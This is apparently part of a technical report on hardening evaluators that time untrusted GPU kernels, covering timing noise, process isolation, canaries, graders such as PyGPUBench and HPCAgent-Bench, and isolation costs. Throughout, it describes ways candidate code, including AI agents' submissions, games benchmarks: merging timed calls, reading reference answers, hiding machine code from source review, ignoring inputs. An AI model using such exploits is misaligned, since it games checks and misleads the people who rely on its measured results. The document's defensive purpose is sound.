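The clock was right in every case. The GPU did work for 345.98 microseconds, and all the work took place within the measured interval. The mistake was to treat a fifteenth of that interval as the time of one call. With $a_i$ and $f_i$ again standing for the arrival of input $i$ and the completion of output $i$, a single interval $T$ around all the calls guarantees only that

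$$T \ge \max_i f_i - \min_i a_i$$

This does not show how long a single call takes alone. A user who needs one multiplication at a time still waits 39.23 microseconds.

Timing each call separately would give $t_i \ge f_i - a_i$ for every call, but only if the evaluator also separates the inputs and outputs. If it timed each call but still made all 15 inputs available early and checked the outputs only at the end, one call would take 346 microseconds and the others almost nothing. The mean would still be about 23 microseconds, and the median would be close to zero, which is even worse.

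The evaluator therefore has to reveal each input only when that input's clock starts, and copy each output before revealing the next input. A candidate then cannot work ahead, because it lacks the later inputs, and if it postpones its work, it has no output to return. This prevents it from merging the calls, so it incurs the startup overhead on each one.

Merging would be a legitimate optimisation for a user who has all 15 problems at once. MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark that has compared systems for running trained AI models since 2019, has separate tests for queries that arrive one at a time and queries that arrive together. Its load generator, which entrants must use unchanged, issues the queries and records the times. In the single-stream setting, it waits for each answer before sending the next query, and measures latency. In the offline setting, it sends all the queries together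 and measures throughput, and the system may group them as it likes.

### Short kernels and changing clock speeds

Evaluators often time several calls together because short kernels are hard to time one by one. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found dozens of KernelBench tasks that took only microseconds on an H100, so launching a kernel could take longer than running it. This fixed overhead makes speedups look smaller. If the baseline takes 10 microseconds, the candidate takes 5 and each launch adds 10, the evaluator measures 20 against 15 and reports a speedup of 1.33× instead of 2×.

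When the main processor waits for the GPU, it may also go to sleep, and waking up takes time. Korolev measured a delay of roughly 130 microseconds that affected some versions of the program more than others. One version seemed to have occasional runs that took four times as long, but a separate test showed that the kernel's own time was steady. Korolev solved this by timing several launches together, which is safe for one's own code. For an untrusted candidate, it's better to put a GPU marker before and after each call, because the markers' times don't depend on when the main processor wakes up.

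Warm-up runs keep one-time delays, such as compiling code on first use, out of the measurement. They also give the GPU time to leave its idle state. *KernelFoundry* warms up for at least one second and at least ten runs, then measures for at least as long again, with the same minimum number of runs, so fast kernels get more repetitions than slow ones. The warm-up inputs must differ from the timed ones, or the candidate can prepare its answers during the warm-up.

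A GPU also changes its clock speed with temperature and power use. Korolev saw it go from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz in a single session. According to *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026), the clock typically varies by 5–15% between measurements made minutes or hours apart, and an optimised program may run at a higher clock because it uses less power, which would account for some of its speedup. A user may get the same benefit, but its size depends on the cooling and on what the GPU was doing before.

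Locking the clock makes the times easier to reproduce but less like those in normal use. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) describes a profiler that held a GB200 at 1.09 GHz instead of 2.06 GHz, and the kernels took 1.82 to 1.84 times as long. The lock slows the computing units, so kernels spend relatively less time waiting for memory. In all 35 profiled cases, the kernel came closer to the hardware's limit with the clock locked, by 0.1% to 47.1%. The faster of two kernels under the lock could therefore be the slower one without it. If the result will guide a production choice, the evaluator should compare the best candidates again at normal clock speeds.

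### Taking turns with the baseline

If the evaluator times the baseline first and the candidate afterwards, any change in the GPU's clock speed in the meantime looks like a difference between the two programs. The evaluator can avoid this by alternating the programs and changing which one goes first. *SANTA++* (2026), which compares two ways of computing attention in a language model, did this on a GPU with an unlocked clock. In all 60 timing runs, the times drifted by more than 5% between the first half and the second, but the drift affected both methods similarly because they took turns.

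Alternating works only if the two runs in a pair share the same disturbance. Chun, whose contest entries ran as separate jobs on a shared service, checked this on 1,354 pairs. The deviations within a pair had a correlation of −0.001, so pairing cancelled none of the noise. Of the pairs for which Chun could tell, only 35% had jobs that overlapped in time. Sharing a GPU can also cause much larger errors. An unrelated job once made one of Korolev's programs appear to take 4.455 milliseconds instead of 0.044. Korolev's test program now does not start if another process is using much of the GPU's memory.

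If the candidate is untrusted, the baseline should run in its own process, even when the two take turns. *SOL-ExecBench* uses stored baseline times, which can't correct for drift and so depend more on the locked clock.

Once it has the pairs, the evaluator needs to summarise them. *EdgeKernelBench* (2026) divides the baseline time by the candidate's time in each pair and reports the median of these ratios. To measure how stable the times are, it uses

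$$\text{rCV} = \frac{1.4826 \cdot \text{median}_i\,|x_i - m|}{m}$$

where $m$ is the median of the measurements $x_i$. For normally distributed noise, this is about the standard deviation divided by the mean, but a single outlier hardly affects it. For example, the times 99, 100, 101, 102 and 180 have a mean of 116 and a median of 101. Their standard deviation is 31% of the mean, but the rCV is only 1.5%. The benchmark counts measurements as stable if the rCV is at most 5%.

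A median is risky if the candidate can move work from one call to another, as the merged launch shows. It can also hide the fact that honest code is slow on a minority of inputs. An evaluator that reports the median should also check the mean, and investigate if it is much larger.

### How small a speedup can it resolve?

How reliably an evaluator can time a kernel depends mostly on how long the kernel runs. *KREX* (2026) repeated the same kernels on two types of GPU. For kernels under 0.1 milliseconds, the 95th percentile of the variation was 12.1% on an NVIDIA H20 and 7.6% on an AMD MI308X. It also ranked the kernels that an agent had written in one session, then measured and ranked them again. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.82, so roughly one pair in eleven changed order. Timings on CPUs vary much less. *KernelShift* (2026) found that repeated timings of the same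 code on Amazon's Graviton4 processor varied by only 0.2%, and that moving to a new machine changed a kernel's speedup by a median of about 1%.

More repetitions help if their errors are independent. Budanaz and colleagues give a formula for the smallest speed ratio that a paired test can detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level:

$$r = \exp\left(\frac{2.8\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

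They use it to compare AI agents over $n$ kernels, but it also applies to $n$ pairs of timings, where $\sigma$ is roughly the relative noise of a single timing.

| Noise of one timing | 10 pairs | 50 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.006× | 1.003× | 1.0006× |
| 1% | 1.013× | 1.006× | 1.001× |
| 5% | 1.065× | 1.028× | 1.006× |

These figures are optimistic because errors within a session are often not independent. One of Korolev's tests gave 0.047 milliseconds in one session and 0.060 in each of three later ones, and no statistic from the first session showed a problem. A thousand more repetitions in that session would have made the result more precise but still wrong. Korolev therefore repeats the whole set of tests three times. *CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark for debugging GPU code, launches each program ten times and flags results that vary by more than 3%. It keeps the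 flagged results, since removing them could bias the selection.

Small samples make a test more likely to accept a kernel that is no faster. Chun tested each new kernel with 5 to 11 pairs, using a threshold meant to accept 5% of kernels with no real gain. With so few pairs, the actual rate was 7–9%, and repeated tests raised it further. To guard against this, Chun also required a gain of at least 0.5%.

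Other evaluators set higher minimums. *CUDA-L1* counts only speedups above 1.01×, although it spends 20 minutes on each task in its final evaluation. *AdapBench* (2026) tests for changes in speed between versions of cloud software. It resamples the measurements many times to obtain a confidence interval, and reports a change only if the whole interval lies outside −3% to +3%.

Even a well-chosen minimum can fail when a search keeps the best of many attempts. If an agent submits 100 equally fast kernels and each measurement has 1% noise, the best will appear about 2.5% faster than the average. The evaluator should therefore time the winner again and use only the new result. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* regrades the best valid version at the end. During training, *CUDA-L1* repeats the measurement on another GPU of the same type when a speedup exceeds 3× or is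 more than twice the previous record, and accepts the speedup only if the two results differ by less than 10%. Repeating the measurement catches random errors, but a candidate that exploits a flaw in the timer will get the same false result on both GPUs.

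## Where should the boundary between evaluator and candidate lie?

A timing method is only as good as the candidate's inability to alter the clock, and that depends on where the candidate runs. An operating system gives each running program, or *process*, its own memory, which other processes normally can't read or change. The evaluator's author decides which parts of the evaluator share a process with the candidate. There are four common arrangements:

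- *Same process*: the evaluator loads the candidate into its own process, as early KernelBench did.
- *Child process*: the evaluator starts another process on the same machine and runs the candidate there.
- *Separate service*: the candidate's author, often an AI agent, sends the code to an evaluator in another container or on another machine, which runs it in a worker process and sends back a result.
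- *Whole application*: the evaluator builds the candidate into a complete program, such as a server for a language model, and measures that program from outside.

| | Same process | Child process | Separate service | Whole application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate can reach | Inputs, answers, comparison, clock and verdict | Whatever the child holds | Whatever the worker holds | The application around it |
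| Clock can resolve | About 0.5 µs | About 0.5 µs from inside the child, 100 µs or more from the parent | As for a child process | Changes of a few percent in the total time |
| Isolation | No | For what stays in the parent | For what stays outside the worker, and it keeps the author out | For the outside clock and checks |
| Freshness | Unreliable, because waiting inputs are within reach | Yes, if the parent releases each input at its call | As for a child process | Mostly, because each step depends on earlier ones |
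| Binding | Unreliable | Yes, if the parent checks the timed outputs | As for a child process | Only if the timed responses are the ones checked |
| Completion | Unreliable | Yes with the parent's clock; otherwise only if the candidate leaves the clock alone | As for a child process | Yes |
| Adequacy | Depends on inputs and tolerance | Depends on inputs and tolerance | Depends on inputs and tolerance | Tests real workloads, but coarsely |

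### What ends up on the candidate's side

Running a submission in a separate process protects only what is kept out of that process. *SOL-ExecBench* compiles and runs each submission in its own subprocess, and replaces the subprocess if the submission crashes or hangs for more than 300 seconds. One submission therefore can't affect the scoring of the next. But the subprocess also receives the reference outputs, so the boundary doesn't keep a submission away from the answers it is checked against.

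The answers are then secret only until they reach the subprocess. A new seed for every run doesn't help, because the subprocess receives the answers to that run's inputs. The benchmark's check for replaced functions would miss a candidate that only reads the answers, so the benchmark has to rely on the language model that reviews the source code.

Even if the child process receives only the inputs and the parent compares the outputs, the evaluator's author must still check what else the child can access. On Linux, a child process can begin as a copy of its parent, including any seed or answers already in memory. It may also run under the parent's user account, with access to the same files. The evaluator should start the child as a fresh program under a separate account before drawing the seed.

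Running the evaluator as a separate service also protects it from the agent that wrote the code. An agent usually has a command line and can search its machine for test data or edit the scoring script. *KernelShift* gives the agent three tools, which compile, evaluate and disassemble a kernel, and sends each request to an evaluator on the target hardware. *KernelZero* (2026) uses a validation server called Keck, which compiles CUDA code on CPUs and passes it to GPU workers. Each worker runs one candidate at a time, in a process that Keck ends when the evaluation finishes or exceeds its time limit.

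The candidate still runs on the service's machine, though. If the worker process also contains the clock and the comparison, hosting the service elsewhere doesn't protect them. The service needs a second boundary, between its worker and the part that issues the verdict.

### Why the clock can't simply move outside

The evaluator can keep everything except the candidate in the parent process, including the clock. This works well for programs that run for a second, but for kernels it conflicts with how GPUs measure time.

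The most precise way to time a kernel is to place markers before and after it in its stream. These markers have a resolution of about 0.5 microseconds, according to *Event Management* in NVIDIA's GPU driver documentation. A marker and its stream must belong to the same *context*, the GPU's counterpart of a process, which holds a program's GPU memory, streams and loaded code. Two processes can share a marker only if its creator has turned timing off, and trying to measure elapsed time with such a marker produces an error. So in the usual setup, where the candidate's process owns its context, the markers have to be in the process that launches the kernel.

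The parent could instead use its own clock. It would send a request, wait until the child reports that the GPU has finished, and read the time. But waking a sleeping process added roughly 130 microseconds in Korolev's measurements, which can be longer than the kernel itself takes to run.

In February 2026, nataliakokoromyti's *Fix batch-and-skip benchmark exploit via per-call timing* proposed that a GPU MODE competition wait for the GPU after each of its 15 calls instead of once at the end, so that submissions couldn't merge the calls. The proposal estimated that this would add about 5 microseconds per call, but when another developer tried it on a kernel that didn't use the exploit, the measured time rose from about 23 to about 266 microseconds. That clock was still in the candidate's process, and moving it to another process would add the time needed to pass messages.

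If the extra 243 microseconds are the same for every kernel, the evaluator would measure 266 microseconds for a kernel that takes 23 and 254.5 for one that takes 11.5, a speedup of 1.05× when the true speedup is 2×. Subtracting the overhead works only if it is very steady, because a 5% variation in it is as large as the difference between the two kernels. For a kernel that runs for 25 milliseconds, the same overhead adds only 1%. Where the task allows it, the simplest remedy is to choose inputs large enough that the kernel runs for many milliseconds.

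The parent could also cross the boundary once per thousand calls, which would reduce the overhead to a quarter of a microsecond per call. But it would then have to hand over a thousand inputs at once, and the candidate could merge the work for those calls. To release the inputs one at a time without crossing the boundary, the evaluator would need its own code in the candidate's process, where the candidate might be able to alter it.

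Another option is to move the GPU context out of the candidate's process instead of moving the clock. *KREX*, a system that lets many benchmarking jobs share a GPU, does this on NVIDIA hardware. It intercepts the candidate's GPU calls and forwards them to a second process, which owns the context and submits the calls to the driver. The forwarding is asynchronous, so most of it overlaps with work on the GPU. At the 95th percentile, measured times were 0.30% too long for kernels over 10 milliseconds, 1.58% for those over 1 millisecond and 3.90% for those over 0.1 milliseconds, even though other jobs were using the same GPUs between measurements.

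An evaluator could adopt this structure by owning the second process and recording the markers there. *KREX* doesn't provide that protection, because its purpose is efficient sharing and the timing script runs in the same process as the candidate. The evaluator would also have to filter the forwarded calls, since otherwise the candidate could request its own markers or streams. The candidate's kernel would still run in the evaluator's context, where it could write to any GPU memory the context has mapped, so the answers and the comparison would need a third process.

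### PyGPUBench: a hardened clock next to the kernel

gpu-mode's *PyGPUBench*, a library in GPU MODE's public code repository, keeps the clock in the candidate's process and makes it harder to tamper with. Its author announced it in the discussion of nataliakokoromyti's proposal, too late for that competition. The library is meant for very short kernels whose authors may be trying to cheat. One measurement goes as follows:

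1. The main process starts a new Python process for the whole benchmark and gives it a temporary file for the results.
2. Before any of the candidate's code runs, the new process generates the inputs and moves them to GPU memory that PyTorch has no record of.
3. It also deletes the name of the results file, which it keeps open, so that the candidate can't open the file by name.
4. Just before a launch, it copies the inputs back to where the candidate expects them, with a small fraction of the values deliberately wrong.
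5. It clears the GPU's cache, which the copying has filled with the inputs.
6. It corrects the wrong values and launches the candidate's kernel.
7. It launches a checking kernel immediately afterwards, which goes through the blocks of the output in random order.

The wrong values, which the developers call canaries, protect the interval in step 5 when the inputs are already in place but the clock isn't yet measuring the kernel. During that interval, leftover work on another stream could start computing early. To prevent this entirely, the library would have to copy the inputs after clearing the cache, but that would put them back into the cache and make the kernel look faster than it is. Correcting the canaries instead puts less than 1% of the data into the cache.

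The protection this gives depends on the task. In the product of two 4,096-wide matrices, each entry depends on 8,192 input values. If 0.5% of the input values are wrong, each entry depends on about 41 wrong values, so an early result is useless. In an operation that treats each number separately, such as ReLU, an early result would be right in more than 99% of its entries. The candidate would still have to read the whole input again to find the wrong entries, which takes about as long as doing the operation properly.

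The last step deals with work that finishes late. The checking kernel uses a GPU feature that lets it start while the previous kernel is finishing, so the candidate has hardly any time to fill in missing results. Because the checker reads blocks in random order, the candidate can't arrange to write the blocks in the order they will be checked. The overlap can slow the candidate slightly, because the checker uses some memory bandwidth while the candidate's last blocks are running.

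The main loop and the clock are in a compiled C++ extension, because Python code can inspect and replace the variables of the Python code that calls it. The results go into the file rather than back through Python, because the library treats the Python runtime as untrustworthy once the candidate has run. The library also keeps the candidate's code out of the main process. In *PyGPUBench* 0.0.2, an early release, the user's test script supplied a function that imported the candidate, and the instructions warned against importing it anywhere else. The later version takes only the candidate's name, so the script never has to import it.

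The developers acknowledge that the design has weaknesses, since "the code is running in the same address space, after all". Compiled code in that process can in principle read the hidden inputs, or change the clock or the results file. The function that generates the inputs also returns the expected outputs, so the answers exist before the candidate runs and are no better protected than the inputs. The developers accept this risk because they think a language model is "still rather unlikely" to produce a compiled extension with sophisticated low-level exploits.

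That assumption looks optimistic. *SOL-ExecBench* reports submissions that hid machine code from source review by disguising it as text and loading it at run time. These submissions didn't necessarily attack the evaluator's memory, but they show that AI agents already use compiled code to get around a check. An evaluator can't simply ban compiled CPU code, because many honest CUDA submissions contain it.

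PyGPUBench is therefore strong on freshness, binding and completion, and weak on isolation. That is a reasonable trade for kernels that run for a few microseconds, provided someone also examines implausible results. The main process can give some warning by timing the whole run with its own clock. If the reported times add up to far less than that measurement, and legitimate kernels of similar speed show no such gap, the difference needs an explanation.

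### HPCAgent-Bench: a separate grader from seed to verdict

HPCAgent-Bench, published in October 2026, has one of the most thoroughly documented graders. Budanaz and colleagues run each agent in a container without special privileges. The agent sees its own workspace, the kernel it has to speed up, and read-only instructions, and it submits a compiled library, a source file or a Python binding. The judge holds two secret seeds, one for practice scores and one for the final grade, and an automatic check confirms that neither seed is in any container image given to an agent.

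For each test, the judge draws the array sizes from a range that the task declares. The contents alternate between uniform, normal and lognormal distributions, unless the task needs special contents, such as a matrix with a certain property. Many of the tasks come from older test suites, and Budanaz and colleagues repaired the inputs of 201 of them. On 18 of the adopted tasks, a solution that ignored its input had passed. New tasks now get an automatic check for this fault, which covers one part of adequacy.

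The judge requires whole numbers and true-or-false values to match exactly, and NaN and infinity to appear in the same positions. For other values, it uses the usual absolute and relative tolerances, but raises the absolute one for long sums:

$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \max\left(\alpha,\; \varepsilon\sqrt{\ell}\,\max_j |r_j|\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of terms in each sum, $\varepsilon$ is the spacing of floating-point numbers near 1 in the format used to accumulate the sum, and $r_j$ are the reference values. For 32-bit numbers, $\alpha$ is 0.00001 and $\varepsilon$ is about 0.00000012. If each output is a sum of a million terms and the largest output is 100, the absolute tolerance rises to about 0.012. The judge uses a slightly different formula for 16-bit formats. The drawback is that one large output loosens the tolerance for all the small ones.

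Many small errors can pass this test entry by entry and still add up, so the judge also limits the error of the output as a whole:

$$\sqrt{\sum_j (c_j - r_j)^2} \;\le\; \rho \sqrt{\sum_j r_j^2}$$

where $c_j$ are the candidate's values and $\rho$ is the relative tolerance. To test the rules, Budanaz and colleagues corrupted correct outputs in 17 ways. Without the whole-output limit, the judge accepted at most 7.0% of the wrong outputs on scientific tasks, and with it at most 3.2%. The judge also runs each program twice on the same public input and rejects it if the results differ by more than rounding explains.

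The judge runs the baseline and the candidate once each to warm up, then times five runs of each. The runs cycle through different draws of the data, in the same order for both programs, and the judge checks the outputs again, so a program that returns its previous output fails. The released version uses six draws, so every run gets new data. The experiments used only four, so two of the five timed runs repeated data the program had already seen. A program that stored all its outputs could have shortened those two runs, but the judge takes the median of the five times, which would still come from a run on new data.

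The judge stops the clock only after synchronizing the GPU and OpenMP, which many programs use to run threads on the CPU. In GPU tasks, the inputs are already in GPU memory when the clock starts, so the measured time doesn't include moving them there.

The verdict on speed has several steps:

1. For each timed input, the judge divides the baseline's median time by the answer's.
2. It runs a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the individual times, and counts the speedup as 1× unless the difference is significant at the 10% level. This changed 215 of the 8,764 correct results.
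3. It leaves out implausible results, meaning speedups above 2,000× on a CPU or 16,000× on a GPU, or times too short for the memory to have delivered the data at twice its peak speed. If every result is implausible, the answer gets 1×.
4. It takes the geometric mean of the remaining speedups, provided that the answer was correct on every test input.

For a task that has to read and write 1 gigabyte, the memory limit in step 3 is 94 microseconds on the AMD processor in the experiments. A separate check of the source code flags programs that sleep, read timers, open files or load further code while running. In all, 54 of 10,633 graded submissions went to manual inspection. Two were C programs, submitted for a CPU task, that contained a compiled GPU program and ran it on the processor's built-in GPU. They produced real answers quickly, but on hardware that the task didn't allow.

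After the agents finish, a separate job grades every answer again on inputs from the final seed. If this second timing produces no valid measurement, the answer keeps its last valid grade. This fallback is practical on a busy computing cluster but risky with untrusted code, because an answer that disrupts the final measurement keeps an earlier grade instead of failing.

These measures keep the agent away from the judge, but Budanaz and colleagues don't describe a similar boundary between the judge's clock and the library the agent submits. The judge synchronizes the library's OpenMP threads, which suggests that the judge and the library share a process during timing. If so, a hostile library could in principle alter the clock or the comparison, as in PyGPUBench, and the only defenses would be the source check, the plausibility limits and manual inspection.

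### Timing the whole application

*RealisticTritonBench* avoids the conflict over the GPU's markers by not using them for the speed score. Its 31 tasks require kernels in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming, and come from changes that developers of three widely used AI frameworks had accepted. The evaluator puts the candidate's kernel into the framework, runs the framework's unit tests, and then measures the accuracy and speed of a complete model that uses the kernel.

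A client in a separate process sends requests to the model and measures two delays, the time to the first token (a word or part of a word) and the average time for each later token. It measures from sending the request to receiving the response, so the delays include work on any stream or thread. The candidate's code runs inside the model server, where it has no direct access to the client's clock. To succeed, a kernel must pass the same unit tests as the accepted version without lowering the model's accuracy, and the model must run at at least 0.98 times its original speed on both measures.

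These requirements exclude many kernels that unit tests accept. On average, the kernels from five model configurations passed all the unit tests on 43% of the tasks but met every requirement on only 19%. One kernel added partial sums in an order that varied from run to run and rounded them differently from the original. Each error was tiny, and the kernel passed its unit tests. But the errors accumulated over dozens of layers and thousands of generated tokens, and the model running the kernel got worse at a standard set of mathematics problems. A unit test could hardly have caught this, because the acceptable error depends on the model that uses the kernel.

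The benchmark's developers argue that the design defeats every kind of cheating listed in *SOL-ExecBench*. This is convincing for hidden work and altered timers. Binding is less certain, because the accuracy and speed tests are separate runs. The client could fix this by also checking the responses it times. Accuracy on a set of problems is also a coarse measure, so it may not change when a kernel is wrong on rare inputs.

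The main loss is resolution. If the original kernel takes up a share $f$ of the total time and the new one is $k$ times as fast, the whole application speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{1 - f + f/k}$$

Repeated measurements in *RealisticTritonBench* varied by about 1%, so the smallest change in the total that one could take seriously is about 2%.

| Kernel's share of total time | Total speedup if the kernel is twice as fast | Kernel speedup needed for a 2% total gain | Kernel slowdown that the 0.98 limit still allows |
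|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005× | Impossible | 3.04× |
| 5% | 1.03× | 1.65× | 1.41× |
| 20% | 1.11× | 1.11× | 1.10× |
| 50% | 1.33× | 1.04× | 1.04× |

If a kernel accounts for 1% of a model's running time, a replacement could take three times as long and still pass the speed requirement, while even an infinitely fast one would cut the total by only 1%. Judging kernels by total time suits someone who runs the model, because such a kernel hardly matters to them, but it is nearly useless for ranking kernels or training a model to write them.

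An evaluator can combine the two kinds of clock by ranking candidates with precise markers next to the kernel, then putting the winner into a real application and timing the application from outside. If a kernel accounts for 20% of the application's running time and the markers show a speedup of 5×, the application should run about 1.19 times as fast. If it runs no faster, either the markers were wrong or the kernel behaves differently in the application, and the evaluator should find out which before accepting the result.

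## What does the isolation cost?

The protections use machine time, and some of them also turn away honest programs. The machine time for one submission is easier to estimate:

$$\text{cost} = A + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(g_i + r_i + c_i + m_i\right) + \sum_{j=1}^{q}\left(h_j + t_j\right)$$

Here $A$ is the time to start a process and compile the candidate. For each of $n$ correctness tests, the evaluator generates an input ($g_i$), runs the reference ($r_i$), runs the candidate ($c_i$), and copies and compares the outputs ($m_i$). Each of the $q$ timing runs, including warm-ups, takes the candidate's running time $t_j$ plus preparation time $h_j$ for steps such as copying inputs and clearing the cache.

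### A budget for a short kernel

Most tasks in *SOL-ExecBench* have 16 workloads, which are versions of the task with different input sizes. Each workload gets three trials of 60 runs, or 180 runs in total. A submission therefore takes 2,880 runs, of which 2,400 are timed.

Suppose a kernel reads two 4,096 × 4,096 arrays of 32-bit numbers and takes 100 microseconds on average, while the reference takes 1 millisecond. Suppose also that the evaluator runs five correctness tests per workload.

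| Step | Repetitions | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the candidate | 2,880 | 100 µs | 0.29 s |
| Clear the cache | 2,400 | 32 µs | 0.08 s |
| Copy the inputs | 2,400 | 34 µs | 0.08 s |
| Run the reference | 80 | 1 ms | 0.08 s |

The times for clearing and copying are the shortest that a B200's memory speed allows. In total, the GPU is busy for roughly half a second.

Start-up usually takes longer than that. *KREX* timed a typical benchmarking command at 2.6 seconds, of which start-up and compilation took 2.1 seconds (81%) and the timing loop only 0.22 seconds. *GPU Forecasters* (2026), a study of language models that predict how fast kernels will run, reports much longer times on an A100. Triton kernels took an average of 20 seconds to evaluate and CUDA kernels took 153 seconds, most of it compilation. The study's 6,446 CUDA evaluations add up to about 273 hours.

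Compilation doesn't need a GPU, so an evaluator can compile many candidates in parallel on CPUs, as *KernelZero* does.

Because start-up takes most of the time, stricter checks on short kernels add fairly little. In the example above, the evaluator could use a new input for every timed run and check every output. At 1 millisecond per reference run, computing the 2,400 answers would take 2.4 seconds. Moving the 67-megabyte outputs to another process at an assumed 50 gigabytes a second would take another 3.2 seconds. These 5.6 seconds would roughly triple the command's 2.6 seconds, but would add less than 4% to the average CUDA evaluation in *GPU Forecasters*. Checking only five of every 50 outputs, chosen after the runs, would reduce the extra time to less than a second.

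The number of timing runs can matter more. *KernelFoundry* spends at least two seconds on each measurement, so 16 workloads would take at least 32 seconds, about a hundred times as long as the 2,880 runs in the example. *KernelZero*, which has to score many kernels during training, makes only two warm-up runs and three timed runs.

### When the reference is slow

Start-up time hardly matters for a scientific program whose reference takes two minutes to run. With ten new inputs, the evaluator needs 20 minutes to compute the reference answers for each submission, even if the candidate finishes in seconds. Tasks outside kernel writing can be this slow. The example evaluation command for GSO, a benchmark in which AI agents write patches to make existing code faster, sets a time limit of 3,600 seconds.

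The candidate itself can also be slow. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of using a language model to search for programs. On one task, packing 26 circles into a square, the average evaluation took 2.9 seconds for programs from one method and 49 seconds for programs from another. For the method with the fastest programs, evaluation took 0.63 hours of a 1.72-hour search. An evaluator needs a time limit to keep one slow candidate from using up the time meant for the others.

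If the evaluator tests a whole round of frozen candidates on one seed, it computes each answer only once. For 100 candidates and the two-minute reference, computing the answers takes 20 minutes instead of 33 hours. Reusing answers this way is safe only if no candidate can leave information for a later one and the evaluator withholds all verdicts until the last candidate has run. The evaluator could also prepare answers while its machines are idle, using each only once, but it would then have to keep them secret for longer. For some tasks, checking an answer takes less computation than recomputing it.

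### What the evaluator can reuse

| Item | Can later submissions reuse it? |
|---|---|
| Baseline times | Yes, on the same hardware with the same settings and software |
| Compiled reference | Yes, if candidates can't write to it |
| Compiled candidate | Yes, if the source code and compiler settings are identical |
| Inputs and answers | Only within a round of candidates frozen beforehand |
| Worker process and its GPU memory | No |

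Baseline times are the most useful of these because they don't depend on the candidate, or on the secret inputs if the baseline's speed is the same for all input values. A new driver or a replacement GPU, even one of the same model, can change these times, so the evaluator's author should measure them again after any such change.

A benchmark may also replace its baseline because somebody has written a better one. *SOL-ExecBench* scores a kernel by comparing its time $t$ with a stored baseline time $b$ and a plausibility bound $L$:

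$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{t - L}{b - L}}$$

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. If the bound is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67. If a later release adopts that kernel as its baseline, the kernel's score drops to 0.5. Scores from the two releases aren't comparable, but the benchmark can recompute old scores from the recorded times without rerunning anything. A person reviews every proposed baseline, which is worth the effort because a baseline with a falsely fast time would lower the score of every legitimate kernel measured against it.

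Reusing a process or its GPU context is riskier but saves time. Creating a context takes hundreds of milliseconds, and NVIDIA's driver creates only one at a time across the whole server, even for different GPUs. *KREX* reports that creating 64 requested at once took more than 30 seconds. Its system therefore keeps its contexts and reuses them across candidates. With one command at a time on each GPU, this raised the throughput of an eight-GPU server from 16.0 to 17.5 commands a minute, or about 9%.

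After each candidate runs, the system releases that candidate's memory and code and checks that the context still works. But releasing memory does not necessarily erase it, so a later candidate might find an earlier one's data. The developers assume that candidates cooperate, and say that the cleanup limits abuse without preventing it. An evaluator of untrusted code should accept the 9% loss and create a new context for each candidate.

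### Keeping a GPU to oneself

Accurate timing needs a GPU that is doing nothing else, so an evaluator wastes the GPU by reserving it for longer than the timing takes. *KREX* describes a session in which an AI agent had a GPU to itself and used it for 3.4% of the time. For most of the rest, the language model was thinking. Reserving the GPU only while a command runs helps, but even then timing took up a median of 12% of each command's running time. The waste matters because the developers' production platform is short of GPUs. Its users submit more than 300,000 kernel benchmarks a day, and at peak hours the waiting jobs need 4.8 times as many GPUs as there are.

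Letting jobs share a GPU distorts the measured times. Commands took 1.5 to 3.2 times as long with eight on each GPU as they did alone. Sharing can also change the ranking. An agent's best kernel took 49.0 microseconds and the next best took 50.3, but when 64 agents shared the hardware, the same two kernels measured 53.9 and 49.3, so the agent would have kept the slower one.

*KREX* lets several commands share a GPU for everything except timing. Before a timed section starts, it waits for the other commands' GPU work to finish and then pauses their processes. With this schedule, the eight-GPU server ran 54.8 commands a minute, 3.4 times the throughput of running one command per GPU. An evaluator of untrusted code can use the same schedule with new contexts, although it will gain less. It should mark the timed sections itself, because a candidate allowed to mark them might reserve the GPU indefinitely.

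Another option is to split each GPU into partitions. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* divided each of eight H200 GPUs into seven partitions to run 56 tasks at once. Each partition had only 18 gigabytes of memory, so the paper had to drop tasks that needed more. A partition also behaves like a smaller GPU, so its timings may not predict which kernel is faster on a whole one. Partitioning is therefore acceptable for finding weaknesses in an evaluator, but not for measuring speeds that will be published.

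Locking the clock is another reason for dedicated hardware, because the setting affects every program on the GPU. Before running a command that changes this setting, *KREX* suspends its other work on that GPU and gives the command the whole device.

Measuring fewer kernels also helps. In *GPU Forecasters*, a language model read candidate kernels and predicted their speedups, and the GPU then measured only the most promising. Measuring the top 5% recovered 77% of the best available speedup, and measuring half recovered 94%. The evaluator uses the predictions only to choose which kernels to measure, so a kernel that fools the model gets measured but doesn't score any higher for it. However, a good kernel may never be measured if the model predicts too low a speedup.

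### Counting instructions instead of seconds

Programming contests have the same problem with ordinary processors. Dietrich and Kostka (2025) explain in *Virtual Time Measurement in Programming Contests* that organisers who want times accurate to within a few percent can judge only one program at a time on each machine, because programs running together would compete for memory and caches. Most of the machine's cores therefore sit idle. Organisers also need identical physical machines, since other customers' work can disturb the timing on a rented cloud machine.

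The Polish Olympiad in Informatics avoids this by counting the instructions a program executes. Modern processors have built-in counters for this, and Linux can read them. To convert a count into seconds, the organisers use a test program that ran for exactly one second on a reference machine. If that program executes 2 billion instructions, one that executes 3 billion has a virtual time of 1.5 seconds, whatever machine it runs on.

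The organisers tested the idea in 2008 by judging all first-round submissions again with an instruction counter. The correlation with the ordinary results was consistently above 0.998. In the 2011 final, they judged each submission both ways and kept the higher score, and from the following school year they relied on instruction counts alone. Dietrich and Kostka list several benefits:

- The organisers can judge many programs at once on one machine.
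- The judging machines needn't be identical, and time limits stay valid when the organisers replace them.
- Judging a program a second time gives the same result.
- Contestants can reproduce the official measurement at home.

Two measures can have a correlation of 0.998 and still differ by several percent near the time limit, because contest submissions range from very fast to very slow. The 2008 contestants also had no reason to optimise for instruction counts, whereas training a program on such a score would optimise for them.

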